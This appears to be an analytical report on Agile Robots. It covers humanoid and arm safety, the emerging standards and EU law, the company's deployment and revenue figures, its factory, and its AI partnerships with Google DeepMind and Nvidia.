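Collision detection doesn't remove the need for a speed limit either. In the spring model, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, which is too soon for an arm to brake 26 kg even if it detects the contact at once. For a chest, the peak comes after about 40 milliseconds, which leaves some time to react. Detection is most useful against trapping, because it can stop the arm from pushing further.

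### Why legs make it harder

In an emergency, cutting the power reliably stops a robot arm on a bench because its brakes lock the joints. The same usually works for a humanoid on a wheeled base. But a legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, so if somebody presses the emergency stop while it is mid-step, it may fall on them.

If the Agile ONE, which is 174 cm tall and weighs 69 kg, tipped over like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it would reach the floor in a little over a second, and its head would land at about 7 m/s. With its centre of mass 0.9 m up, the fall would release about 600 joules, while the chest limit in the Thor calculation corresponds to 1.6 joules. A person underneath wouldn't absorb all the energy of the fall, and a real robot would probably crumple, but padding couldn't make up such a large difference.

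The robot therefore needs a different kind of safe stop, such as kneeling with its motors still powered. This makes the balance controller a safety function, so the motors, sensors and computer it relies on all have to keep working when something else has gone wrong.

A walking robot can hurt people even if it doesn't fall. If the Agile ONE's entire weight counts as moving mass and it carries 20 kg, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 allows it to walk into someone's chest at up to about 0.37 m/s, less than a fifth of its advertised walking speed. This is only a rough guide, because ISO/TS 15066 was not meant for walking robots, but it suggests that a humanoid walking at full speed has to stay away from people.

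### Unfinished standards and a new law

Most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lagged behind the technology. The proposal for a new standard at ISO, the international standards body, notes that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply in factories.

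The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027, but Novanta is more closely involved in the work. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

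Part 1 covers only the robot, and a separate Part 2 will cover its use in a particular workplace, where much of the danger arises. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that walks only by teleoperation, even though that robot could fall over just as easily.

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some older texts give 14 January, which the EU has since corrected, according to IBF Solutions. Machines already placed on the market under the directive can stay on the market. This exemption covers individual machines, not whole models, so a Thor arm that Agile Robots first supplies in February 2027 has to meet the new rules even if the model is older.

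The regulation covers software and autonomous systems as well as mechanical parts. Since 27 July 2026, an amendment has also made it the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), makers should no longer need a second assessment under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add detailed AI requirements to the regulation. Until then, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, and the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full.

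A company may avoid many of these AI requirements if it uses an AI model only to decide how the robot moves and detects people with a conventional laser scanner. This gives it a commercial reason, in addition to the technical ones, to keep the two functions separate.

### What Agile Robots has documented

The Thor brochure of March 2026 advertises "safe collision detection" for all five arms, but neither the brochure nor the product page names a certificate or standard. The arms may well have certificates, since makers often list them in the manual or in the declaration that EU law requires them to supply. A buyer should ask for the document for the exact arm and controller, which should list each safety function, such as a limit on tool speed, and its reliability.

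The Thor 7 Pro's force accuracy of 0.5 N is no substitute for a safety function, because it applies only when the sensors work. A safety function must also handle a failed sensor, typically by comparing two independent readings and stopping the arm if they disagree.

The Agile ONE's proximity sensors, ring-shaped lights and the light strip on the back of its head show only that Agile Robots intends it to work safely beside people. The lights may warn people, but they can't stop the robot. The legged version will also be harder to certify than an arm as long as ISO 25785-1 is a draft, because testing bodies have no finished standard for balance.

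Agile Robots is also working with Halos for Robotics, an Nvidia safety system that combines AI computing and safety functions on one platform. Nvidia launched it on 22 June with the humanoid maker Agility as its first user (Nvidia, 2026). The argument for it is that older methods are too crude for humanoids. Quartz (2026) notes that a robot that freezes whenever somebody comes near can't pass a tool or help carry a load.

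In October, Ciupek listed Agile Robots among the companies integrating Halos into their safety architectures. For the Agile ONE SN, the 1.4 m research humanoid due early in 2027, the integration was then still only planned, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达扩展机器人平台 人形机器人参考平台Agile ONE SN明年初上市* (2026). It is unclear which parts of Halos the SN will use, because the robot has a Jetson Thor computer, while Nvidia describes the IGX Thor as the hardware foundation of Halos (neither is related to Agile Robots' Thor arms). Adopting a supplier's safety system doesn't certify the robot, because Agile Robots is still responsible for the balance control, brakes and motors.

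### A safety layer around a learned controller

With a conventional program, an engineer knows every movement in advance and can check each one for places where a hand might get trapped. A vision-language-action model generates its movements as it runs, so the engineer has to assume that the arm could be anywhere within reach, moving in any direction at the highest speed available.

Testing can't replace that assumption. Engineers often require a robot's safety functions to meet performance level d under the control-system standard ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Conventional safety circuits can reach this level because engineers know how their components fail and can duplicate the important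 ones, but nobody can yet analyse a large neural network in that way.

The usual solution is a separate layer between the model and the motors. It checks every command against fixed limits on speed, force and distance, and slows or stops the arm if a command would break one. A Thor 7 Pro with a tool speed limit of 0.38 m/s would stay below the chest limits whatever the model's command, though not below the limit for a trapped hand.

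The safety layer has to be independent of the model to add much protection. If both use the same camera and network to recognise people, both will miss anyone the network overlooks. Separate sensors and a separate processor make it unlikely that they fail together. On a legged robot, the layer also has to bring the machine down safely, so it needs to control balance as well as the power switch.

Such a layer does not account for what the robot is holding, so it would let a model carry an open blade past somebody's arm if the movement stayed within the speed limit. DeepMind tests whether its models recognise such hazards, but until they do so very reliably, the factory has to control which objects the robot can pick up.

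## How many robots are in use, and what visitors to the factories saw

When Agile Robots announced its Series F in November 2026, it said that more than 20,000 of its automation solutions were in use worldwide, dpa reported in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. That would be a respectable number for a company whose first arm appeared in 2019. Universal Robots, which has the largest installed base of any collaborative robot maker, has shipped over 110,000, according to Sacra.

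An earlier figure comes from Agile Robots' *Smart Robotics “Made in Bavaria”* (2025), the announcement of its new Munich headquarters. The published total doubled within about six months of that announcement and then stopped moving:

| Date | Figure | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 10,000 | automation solutions delivered | Agile Robots |
| Late 2025 | over 20,000 | robotic systems deployed | Sacra |
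| March 2026 | over 20,000 | robotics solutions | Agile Robots' DeepMind announcement |
| November 2026 | over 20,000 | automation solutions in use | Ostfriesen-Zeitung |

### What a solution could be

The wording changed along with the number, from robots delivered to robots in use, which should exclude any that owners have stopped using. Some of the early arms have probably been retired by now, because electronics factories change their products often and the working life that Franka Emika gave for its Panda arm amounts to little more than two years of running day and night. If Agile Robots has relabelled its total deliveries as robots in use, the November figure is too high.

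According to dpa, the company's products range from driverless vehicles and complete production cells to arms, hands and grippers. Any of these could count as a solution. Sacra says the company works project by project, planning and installing a solution to each customer's automation problem. One such solution could contain a dozen robots, in which case 20,000 would understate the number of machines. But if a gripper sold on its own also counts, the number of robots is lower. Sacra nonetheless refers to a "20,000-unit installed base" and calls it an advantage that Agile Robots' rival Neura Robotics has not yet matched.

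The total probably includes the products of acquired companies, since Agile Robots presents its own products and those of its subsidiaries as one portfolio in its profile for the Hanover trade fair.

The best-documented part of the 20,000 total is BMW's fleet of iw.hubs, the driverless vehicles from idealworks. BMW had more than 600 of them when Agile Robots took over idealworks in 2023, and Sacra put the number at more than 850 in mid-2026. Each can carry up to 1,000 kg at up to 8 km/h. A fleet of 850 is about 4% of the total. Franka's arms may be a larger part, but Sacra gives no number for them. The nearly 1,400 publications that featured Franka robots in 2024 are little help in estimating it, because a laboratory can write several papers with one arm.

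### Ten thousand more in six months

According to Sacra, the total roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, partly because of the BMW vehicles. Those vehicles can't have contributed much, because BMW's fleet grew by about 250 in nearly three years, which is 2.5% of the increase of 10,000.

It is also unlikely that Agile Robots sold 10,000 robots in those six months. Sacra estimates the company's revenue for the whole of 2025 at $339 million, or about €300 million. If half of that came in the second half of the year, then:

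€150 million ÷ 10,000 = €15,000 per solution

The €15,000 figure already assumes the company earned nothing from other work. Laboratories used to pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a Panda arm, so at €15,000 most of the new solutions would have to be very cheap arms or accessories.

The figure of 20,000 solutions fits better with the company's total revenue to date. Agile Robots said in June 2025 that its revenue had doubled in each of the past four years and had reached €200 million. That implies about €100 million in 2023, €50 million in 2022, €25 million in 2021 and €12.5 million in 2020. Adding Sacra's estimate for 2025 brings the total to about €690 million, or €34,000 for each of the 20,000 solutions, which is roughly the price of one arm. Complete production cells cost far more, so most of the solutions are probably single machines.

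A total of 20,000 is therefore plausible, but the sudden doubling is hard to explain by sales. The figure of "over 10,000" may have been out of date in June 2025, when the true number could have been 15,000 or more. Agile Robots may also have started counting machines it had previously left out, possibly those from the thyssenkrupp unit, now Krause Automation, which joined the group around the end of 2025 and had decades of machinery in customers' plants. Machines from Franka, idealworks and BÄR are a less likely explanation because those companies had been in the group since 2023.

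The simplest explanation is that the figure was out of date, because this seems to have happened again. The published total stayed at over 20,000 between late 2025 and November 2026, a period in which the company expected its revenue to double. Press offices often reuse a standard paragraph about their company for months.

Sacra also argues that the installed base gives Agile Robots industrial data that companies that make only humanoids can't match. But customers have to agree to share their data, so the number of robots that supply training data could be far below 20,000.

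### Revenue and losses

Accounts are more reliable than press releases. Agile Robots' entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2023) confirms that the company must publish its accounts and includes those for 2021. They would show whether revenue that year was close to the €25 million implied by the claimed doublings.

For later years, Sacra reports one audited figure, makes one estimate and passes on one company forecast:

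| Year | Revenue | Change | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €199 million | about +100% | audited accounts; the change is the company's claim |
| 2025 | about €300 million | +51% | estimate by Sacra |
| 2026 | about €600 million | about +100% | company forecast |

Sacra gives most of its figures in dollars. In dollars, the 2025 increase is 58%, from $215 million to $339 million. That percentage differs from the one in euros because the euro rose against the dollar.

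The company almost certainly lost money on its operations in 2024. Sacra puts its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, at about 32%. That makes a gross profit of roughly €64 million, compared with about €83 million spent on research and development:

€64 million − €83 million = −€19 million

Salaries for sales and administration add to that. The published loss could still be smaller, because accounting rules let companies treat some development costs as investments. Interest and subsidies also add income. Agile Robots does not expect to be profitable until 2028 or 2029.

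Craft, a company database, gives very different figures for 2024, with revenue of €103.4 million, gross profit of €17.3 million and net profit of €13.1 million. Craft's figures may cover only the parent company, while Sacra's cover the whole group, but Craft does not specify. The net profit could also be a loss entered without its minus sign.

Craft's most surprising entry is €707 million in cash for 2024, nearly twice the roughly $390 million that Agile Robots raised in funding rounds with published amounts before 2026. A company that loses money can hold that much cash only if investors or lenders have supplied it. If the entry is right, Agile Robots received several hundred million euros in unannounced funding before 2025. That would support its claim to have raised about $2 billion in total and make Chen's statement about the small Chinese stake more believable. But the database could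 have the wrong unit, and the actual figure could be €707,000. The 2024 balance sheet would show which is correct.

### How much of the growth was bought

Franka, idealworks and BÄR were all part of the Agile Robots group for a full year for the first time in 2024, so acquisitions contributed to the doubling of revenue that year. Their share of the increase is unclear without the three companies' own revenue figures.

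Agile Robots' growth is easiest to interpret in 2025, because its only new subsidiary for most of that year was audEERING, the small voice-analysis company. If Sacra's estimate is right, revenue grew strongly, by about 51%, and most of the increase must have come from businesses the group already owned. Universal Robots' revenue fell by 15.5% in the same year, to $308 million, so Agile Robots would be ahead of it on Sacra's estimate. KUKA's revenue, at €3.9 billion, was still about 13 times that of Agile Robots.

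Krause's revenue, in the hundreds of millions of euros, makes the 2026 forecast much harder to judge. If Krause contributes €200 million of the forecast €600 million, the rest of the group would grow by a third, to €400 million, but if it contributes €300 million, the rest would not grow. Its contribution may be lower than its earlier revenue suggests, because Agile Robots bought only "large parts" of the thyssenkrupp unit in Europe and North America, according to Munich Startup.

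Staff numbers show a similar pattern. Agile Robots had more than 1,000 employees in November 2022, according to MRK-Blog's *Agile Robots presents its manufacturing in Kaufbeuren* (2022). The company reported more than 2,300 in June 2025 and more than 2,500 that November. A year later it had over 3,500, of whom more than 2,000 were developers. About 650 of the last 1,000 employees added came with the thyssenkrupp unit, so without it the workforce grew by about 350, or 14%. The growth between 2022 and 2025 is harder to break down because it includes Franka's 100 employees and unknown numbers from idealworks and BÄR.

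### Humanoids: capacity, forecasts and output

Agile Robots opened its humanoid factory in Fürstenfeldbruck early in 2026. By November, according to dpa, the Agile ONE was in series production there. The published volumes are of several different kinds:

| Quantity | Number | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the Fürstenfeldbruck factory | up to 10,000 a year | design figure |
| Humanoids produced in 2026 | about 2,000 | forecast from November 2026 |
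| Humanoids produced in 2027 | about 4,000 to 6,000 | possible doubling or tripling |
| Small research humanoids in 2027 | 1,000 to 2,000 | company plan |
| Humanoids finished so far | unknown | |
| Humanoids at paying customers | unknown | |

Capacity is what a factory could build if it had enough parts, workers and orders. A capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year means 40 a day over 250 working days. The 2026 forecast of 2,000 is a fifth of that, or an average of eight a day. The company may well run short of parts before it runs short of floor space. If all 2,000 humanoids have two Agile Hands, it needs 4,000 hands with 64,000 motor-driven finger joints, each with its own torque sensor.

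Agile Robots presented its factory in Kaufbeuren to visitors in November 2022 but planned to build up production there only from the turn of the year, so we can't use the opening date as the start of output.

The 2026 forecast is the most reliable of the three. Stanciuc reported it on 12 November, seven weeks before the end of the year, when the company must have known roughly how many robots it had built. She doesn't give that number or explain which robots count. The forecast may include the wheeled version, which is much easier to build than a walking machine.

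A separate forecast also mentions 2,000 robots. In October, Chen announced 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids for universities and company laboratories, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026). These are the Agile ONE S and SN, which are 1.4 m tall and weigh about 34 kg. Production was due to begin by the end of 2026, with most of the robots following in 2027. Reuters did not mention where Agile Robots would build them. If they count towards the 4,000 to 6,000 humanoids possible in 2027, they will make up between a sixth and half of that total. Research robots that gather data in a laboratory also do a very different job from factory robots that replace a shift of manual work.

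Agile Robots will probably keep some of the humanoids because it needs them for its own tests and data collection. Its revenue forecast gives a rough idea of how many it expects to sell. If it sold all 2,000 in 2026 at €50,000 each, a price chosen only for illustration, they would bring in €100 million. Added to €300 million from the existing business and €200 million from Krause, that would reach the €600 million forecast with no growth in arms or vehicles. Either the robots are much cheaper than that, or Agile Robots does not expect to sell most of them this year.

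Demand in 2027 depends partly on the US ban on importing humanoid robots. In September Chen was hoping for an exemption, according to Unternehmen-heute's *US-Importverbot für humanoide Roboter*. Reuters named two potential customers for the small humanoids, Stanford University and ETH Zurich in Switzerland, and Stanford may be unable to buy one without an exemption. If the ban lasts, the company could use some of the Series F money to build humanoids in America, but a new factory would be unlikely to increase output much in 2027.

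Agile Robots expects the market for humanoids to overtake the car industry in the coming years, according to ntv's *Münchener Roboter-Startup* (2026). The forecast covers all makers together and is much less useful than a list of orders would be. Neura has at least disclosed an order book of €1 billion, although its audited figures are not public.

### Inside the Munich laboratories and the humanoid factory

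Two German trade journalists visited Agile Robots and published reports in September and October 2026. Ciupek wrote in September that people carry out the final assembly of the humanoids in Fürstenfeldbruck. Christa's report has a headline about a place where robots build robots, but according to a caption in its picture gallery, people still help to build them. Both descriptions can be accurate if robots make or prepare some of the parts.

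Assembly by hand is reasonable at eight humanoids a day, particularly when their configurations vary, because an automated line pays off when it repeats the same steps thousands of times. The case for automation would be stronger at 40 a day. The work involves fitting screws, plugs and cables, which Agile Robots wants its humanoids to do for other manufacturers. Demonstrating them on its own final assembly would be convincing, because the company could publish every failure without asking a customer for permission.

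Much of the activity in Munich serves to collect training data. Christa visited the headquarters, the factory and the company's Robot Academy, where Franka arms gather data. In October, Ciupek described a laboratory method for training two-armed robots, which he compared to a computer game transferred into reality. He also described humanoids in a test laboratory at different stages between teleoperation and control by pretrained movement models. Usually in this process, a model trained on the operator's recordings gradually takes over the work while the operator corrects its mistakes.

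People at the company share Christa's view that training data is the main bottleneck. Schön-Behanzin told Lüber that a good robot needs hardware, artificial intelligence and data, and Chen named the quality of real-world training data as an unsolved problem, along with battery life and weight distribution. Their opinions are hardly independent, since Christa formed his on a tour the company hosted. But a chief executive who has just raised $500 million has little to gain from inventing technical problems, so Chen's admission deserves some weight.

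The training data probably lacks variety more than hours. An operator who records four usable hours a day, 220 days a year, produces 880 hours, two and a half times as much as the whole DROID dataset. Agile Robots can easily afford twenty operators, who would produce 17,600 hours a year. But they would all work in the same building, with similar tables and lighting. Customers' factories are more varied, but the company needs permission to record there.

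The cable threading that Agile Robots is taking from a robotics competition into practical use is a good test of a robot's hands. Yet even a visitor who watches closely learns little about how often the robot fails. A rule of thumb from statistics shows why. If a robot succeeds n times in a row without a failure, then with 95% confidence:

failure rate < about 3 ÷ n

Even after a long demonstration of 30 perfect attempts, a robot's true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. On a production line that threads one cable a minute, that would mean up to 48 failures in an eight-hour shift. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row, or a little over six shifts.

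The rule also works only if the attempts resemble ordinary work. On a guided visit, the host chooses the task, the cable and the time, and engineers may have spent the morning adjusting the robot. From a few metres away, a teleoperated humanoid can look exactly like one that an AI model controls, so visitors have to ask which one they are seeing.

Visits are better evidence for simpler facts. The two journalists' reports show that the factory exists, that humanoids were being assembled there by September, and that people were doing at least part of the work. A visitor could also count the finished robots in the hall to help check the forecast of 2,000.

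### Audi, BMW and Foxconn

Stanciuc gave no task, duration or result for the tests with Audi. She mentioned only Agile Robots' "latest systems", which may not refer to humanoids.

The strongest evidence of regular use comes from BMW. Its fleet of iw.hubs has grown by about 40% since 2023, and the company would be unlikely to buy 250 more vehicles if the first 600 kept breaking down. However, BMW kept a stake in idealworks after the takeover, so it benefits if the product succeeds. Carrying loads across a factory is also easier than assembly, because a vehicle may still deliver its load if it stops a few centimetres off, whereas an error of one centimetre makes an arm miss the socket.

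Sacra lists BMW as a deployment partner of Figure AI, an American rival of Agile Robots, so success with vehicles hasn't made the carmaker an exclusive customer for humanoids either.

Foxconn, the other large customer that Sacra names, is also a shareholder. Agile Robots has not named Audi as an investor, so an order from Audi after its tests would be more persuasive than another from BMW or Foxconn.

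The number of robots is a poor guide to reliability, because a machine that stops every hour counts the same as one that stops once a year. A factory manager would want to know how many hours the robots worked, how often they stopped, and how often a person had to step in. At one cycle a minute, a 1% failure rate means about five interruptions a shift, while a 0.1% rate means about one every two shifts. Audi could measure the difference in a couple of weeks.

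## What the Google DeepMind agreement says, and the Nvidia agreement beside it

Agile Robots and Google DeepMind announced a partnership on 24 March 2026, mainly to make robots more reliable by training AI models on data from the robots' own work. They have not published the contract, so the only evidence of its terms is a short announcement and a few remarks Chen made to a trade publication.

### What the two companies agreed

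In the announcement, Agile Robots calls the arrangement a "strategic research partnership". DeepMind contributes its Gemini Robotics models, and Agile Robots contributes its hardware and some of its own AI software. The two teams plan to deploy robots, collect data, train the models on it and repeat the process. They will start with industrial and manufacturing tasks.

A research partnership is a looser commitment than a supply contract, which sets a quantity and a price, and it may never lead to a product for sale. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, also described the partnership as research. Chen talked more about the business, saying that Gemini models in Agile Robots' products would put the company at the front of a fast-growing market. But neither promised that customers would be able to buy a robot that runs Gemini.

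The companies have not explained how their software would fit together. DeepMind divides the work much as the Agile ONE's control system does. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics-ER plans the task, and a vision-language-action model carries it out. It is only a guess, but a sensible division could therefore be for Gemini to take over the upper two of the humanoid's three layers while Agile Robots' own controllers continue to handle contact forces in the lowest.

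Starting in factories suits Agile Robots because its customers are there, but factories are a hard place to start using a learned model because few failures are acceptable on a production line.

Most of the details that a customer or an investor would look for are missing from the announcement:

| Missing detail | What is known from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Which robots | DeepMind has run its models on Franka arms |
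| Money | nothing |
| Start, end and milestones | Chen mentioned phases, without dates |
| Customers | nothing |
| Exclusivity | both companies also work with others |
| Who owns the data | Chen mentioned agreed rules, without describing them |

No sum is given, so it isn't clear which company pays the other, if either does. Agile Robots could be buying a licence, or DeepMind could be paying for robots and recordings. Perhaps each covers its own costs, since Agile Robots would have had good reason to advertise an order from Google.

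The agreement is probably not broadly exclusive. DeepMind was already working with two other humanoid makers, and in October Agile Robots launched a robot for a competing AI model from Nvidia. The agreement could still include a narrower exclusive right, for instance to one industry or one type of arm. A broad one would conflict with DeepMind's plans, because Parada wants to build an intelligence layer "used by every robot" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*).

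### Where the list of robots comes from

The link between the agreement and particular robots comes from The Robot Report. Wessling and Demaitre mention the humanoid in their headline but don't quote anyone from either company saying that it will run DeepMind's models. They also write that the Agile ONE builds on the company's existing products, including the Agile Hand, the FR3, the Diana 7 and the Thor arms.

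That sentence describes what Agile Robots makes, but under a headline about DeepMind, readers can easily mistake it for a list of the robots that will run Gemini. Automation World's April article, *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (2026), kept closer to the announcement and did not name a robot.

The headline may still be right. The reporters were in contact with Chen, who may have told them more than they quoted, and DeepMind's other two partnerships are about humanoids. On technical grounds, the Franka arms are the most likely candidates because DeepMind already had models running on them. The list in The Robot Report is weak evidence for the Diana 7 and the Thor arms.

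In the article, Chen added that the collaboration consists of a series of development and deployment phases, in which the teams keep testing and improving the system, and that he expected to share progress over time. He also said that data from working robots would help improve the system "within the framework of agreed data governance and security standards".

Some rules on data exist, but Chen did not explain whether DeepMind may use recordings from Agile Robots' customers to improve a competitor's robot, whether customers can refuse, or who keeps the recordings if the partnership ends. A manufacturer thinking of taking part would need these answers.

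### How the data loop should work

Agile Robots calls the exchange of data and models an "AI flywheel", after the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning. The announcement covers it in a single sentence. In practice, such a loop would probably have these steps:

1. Operators record examples of a job by teleoperation, and DeepMind fine-tunes a model on them for one of Agile Robots' machines.
2. Agile Robots installs the machine in a customer's factory or one of its own. The model controls it while people supervise.
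3. The robot's computer stores the camera images, the joint positions, the model's commands and, if the arm has the sensors, the joint torques.
4. People or software sort the attempts into successes and failures and mark where each failure began. If an operator took over, the recording also includes a correction.
5. DeepMind trains a new version of the model on the selected recordings, together with data from other robots.
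6. The teams compare the new version with the old one on the same job. If it does better, Agile Robots installs it and tries it on harder jobs, which produce new recordings.

A robot making one attempt a minute over two eight-hour shifts would record 960 attempts a day. In about eight days, ten such robots would record as many attempts as DROID has successful recordings, though the factory recordings would be far more alike.

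DeepMind would gain access to conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as oily parts, worn sockets and changing light. Agile Robots would get a model it would struggle to develop alone, since its research budget also has to cover arms, hands and vehicles.

DeepMind may benefit more from this exchange in the long run. Unless the contract forbids it, DeepMind can use an improved model on every partner's robots, including those of Agile Robots' competitors, while Agile Robots depends on continued access to the model. But Agile Robots earns money from its robots, so a better model is worth a lot to it even if competitors get the same one.

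### What could break the loop

Customers might not let the recordings leave the factory. A camera on a robot that assembles an unreleased phone will film the phone, and may also film people working nearby. In Germany, works councils have a say in equipment that can monitor employees. A factory could keep its recordings on site and use them to fine-tune its own copy of the model. This would improve only that factory's robots, and DeepMind would not get the data it needs for step 5.

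Differences between robot bodies also weaken the loop. In July, Parada called the transfer of skills from one body to another "incredibly difficult". *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind's product page for its latest model, advertises control of robots of any shape or size, but a model that can learn to control any robot may still need new examples for each one. The Agile ONE can still learn where a part belongs and the order of assembly from a recording of a Thor 12 with a simple gripper, but not how to hold the part.

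This also limits the value of the robots Agile Robots has already sold. A driverless vehicle never grasps anything, and an arm that repeats a fixed program may not have a camera. To supply useful data, the company would have to add cameras and recording equipment to many of these machines or install new robots.

Failures are the most useful recordings, because they show what the model still gets wrong, but a good robot produces few of them. For ten robots that each make 960 attempts a day:

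| Failure rate | Failures a day | Time to collect 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 10 days |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 3.5 months |
| 0.01% | about 1 | nearly 3 years |

The loop slows just as the robot approaches the reliability a factory needs. More robots would help, and so would deliberately setting up difficult cases in a laboratory or simulation.

Many failures don't leave a complete recording either. If a worker frees a jammed plug by hand, the cameras capture the mistake, but no robot commands are recorded that show how to correct it. To record them, an operator would have to fix the problem by teleoperation, holding up the production line. A factory manager who has to meet a daily target will usually prefer to have the worker fix it by hand.

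### How DeepMind's other partners compare

Agile Robots had access to DeepMind's technology before the March 2026 agreement. When DeepMind introduced its first Gemini Robotics models in 2025, Agile Robots was one of the "trusted testers" of the reasoning model, alongside Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Enchanted Tools, according to The Verge Today's *Google deepmind gemini robotics ai models*. The American humanoid maker Apptronik was already working with DeepMind on a new generation of humanoids. The agreement therefore moved Agile Robots from a group of testers into a smaller group of research partners.

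The agreement with Boston Dynamics is the closest comparison, since it came only eleven weeks earlier and also combines Gemini Robotics models with a partner's hardware. Boston Dynamics (2026) gave more detail than Agile Robots. It named its new Atlas humanoid as the robot and the car industry as the starting point, and said that both companies would host the research, beginning within months. It didn't mention a price, an end date or who would own the data, so Agile Robots' silence on these points is not unusual.

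| | Agile Robots | Boston Dynamics | Apptronik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership public since | March 2026 | January 2026 | 2025 or earlier |
| Robot | none named | Atlas | Apollo |
| Starting point | industry in general | car industry | humanoids in general |
| Carmaker involved | none named | Hyundai, the majority owner | Mercedes-Benz, in a pilot |

Boston Dynamics has an advantage in collecting data. Its majority owner, Hyundai, has car factories and can record there without asking an outside customer. Agile Robots can also record in its own plants, but those are smaller and mostly build robots. To record car production, it has to persuade customers such as BMW, or Audi once its tests are over.

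Apptronik has shown the most progress publicly. On 10 November, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported a pilot in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes how the robot picks metal brackets out of bins and places them in containers in the order the line needs them. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate but did not give the number of attempts. The new model is available only to DeepMind's robotics partners.

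There is no comparable result for Agile Robots. The closest is Parada's July post on Gemini Robotics 2, in which she thanks the teams at Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots for their support. One of the robots in the post, a two-armed Franka Duo from Agile Robots' subsidiary, did jobs such as packing objects tightly into a container. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), published the same month, presented a Franka Duo and an Apollo 2 working together under DeepMind's reasoning model.

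The March agreement may have contributed to these demonstrations, but DeepMind could have done them without it. Its researchers had trained a model on a pair of Franka arms in 2025, and any laboratory can buy the hardware. Parada's post doesn't mention the Agile ONE or a Thor arm. For delicate five-fingered work, such as tying knots, DeepMind used hands made by Sharpa on Apptronik's robot, although its new partner, Agile Robots, makes the Agile Hand.

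By early December, neither company appears to have published a joint result from a factory. That isn't alarming after eight months, since Apptronik's pilot became public more than a year and a half after the first Gemini Robotics models, and Chen promised updates without giving a date.

### The Nvidia agreement and the Agile ONE SN

On 21 October, Agile Robots and Nvidia presented the Agile ONE SN, the small research humanoid, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin. They chose its configuration together. The robot comes with GR00T 1.7, an Nvidia vision-language-action model that competes with Gemini Robotics. This agreement is much more concrete than the DeepMind one because it has a named robot, a specification, potential buyers and a launch date.

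The SN combines the body of the Agile ONE S with Nvidia's computer and Wuji's hands. Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026) lists cameras in the head and wrists, a laser scanner and joints that produce up to 140 N·m. Each arm can carry 3 kg, enough for a bottle or a power tool. Reported weights for the robot vary from about 34 kg (Reuters) to 40 kg (凤凰网科技) and 43 kg (Gasgoo). The lowest figure may leave out the hands or the battery.

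Laboratories would buy the ready-made configuration mainly to save time. A research group that orders a body, hands, cameras and a computer from different suppliers first has to make them work together. Spencer Huang, who is responsible for robotics products at Nvidia, told Reuters that it could save two or three months. Nvidia also supplies the software for recording demonstrations, generating extra data in simulation, and training and testing the model.

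Agile Robots hopes this research will also help its industrial business. According to EconoTimes, the company says developers can transfer skills from the SN to the full-size Agile ONE. The SN has 31 degrees of freedom in its body and 20 in each hand, for a total of 71, the same total Electronics360 gave for the Agile ONE.

A matching number of degrees of freedom is weak evidence that a movement will transfer from one robot to another. Nvidia's June 2026 reference humanoid, which uses a body from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, also has 31 without its hands. The SN is about 80% as tall as the Agile ONE. If its arms are shorter in proportion, joint angles that put the Agile ONE's hand 60 cm from its shoulder would put the SN's hand only 48 cm away. The two robots also have different hands. Researchers could probably transfer the general approach to a task, but they would still have to fine-tune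 the model on the Agile ONE.

The Unitree design also shows that Nvidia doesn't depend on Agile Robots. Nvidia presented that robot as a single open platform for academic research a few months before it introduced the SN for much the same customers. Agile Robots gives Nvidia a European alternative to a Chinese robot body, although the SN's hands still come from Shenzhen.

### Depending on an AI supplier

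Agile Robots has Gemini, GR00T and its own AI model for its robots. It can use each one where it works best, and can negotiate better if DeepMind raises its price. But each model needs its own fine-tuning and testing on every type of robot, and customers will want to know which one their robot uses and who will maintain it in ten years.

GR00T is easier to keep using than Gemini Robotics. Nvidia has released GR00T 1.7 openly, so a laboratory that has downloaded it can keep using and modifying it even if Nvidia stops supporting it. DeepMind gives only its partners access to its latest vision-language-action model, so if the partnership ended, Agile Robots might have to replace the model in every robot that used it. Google could also start to favour its own robotics business. Wessling and Demaitre mention that Intrinsic, which develops software for industrial robots, recently joined Google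 and will work closely with DeepMind.

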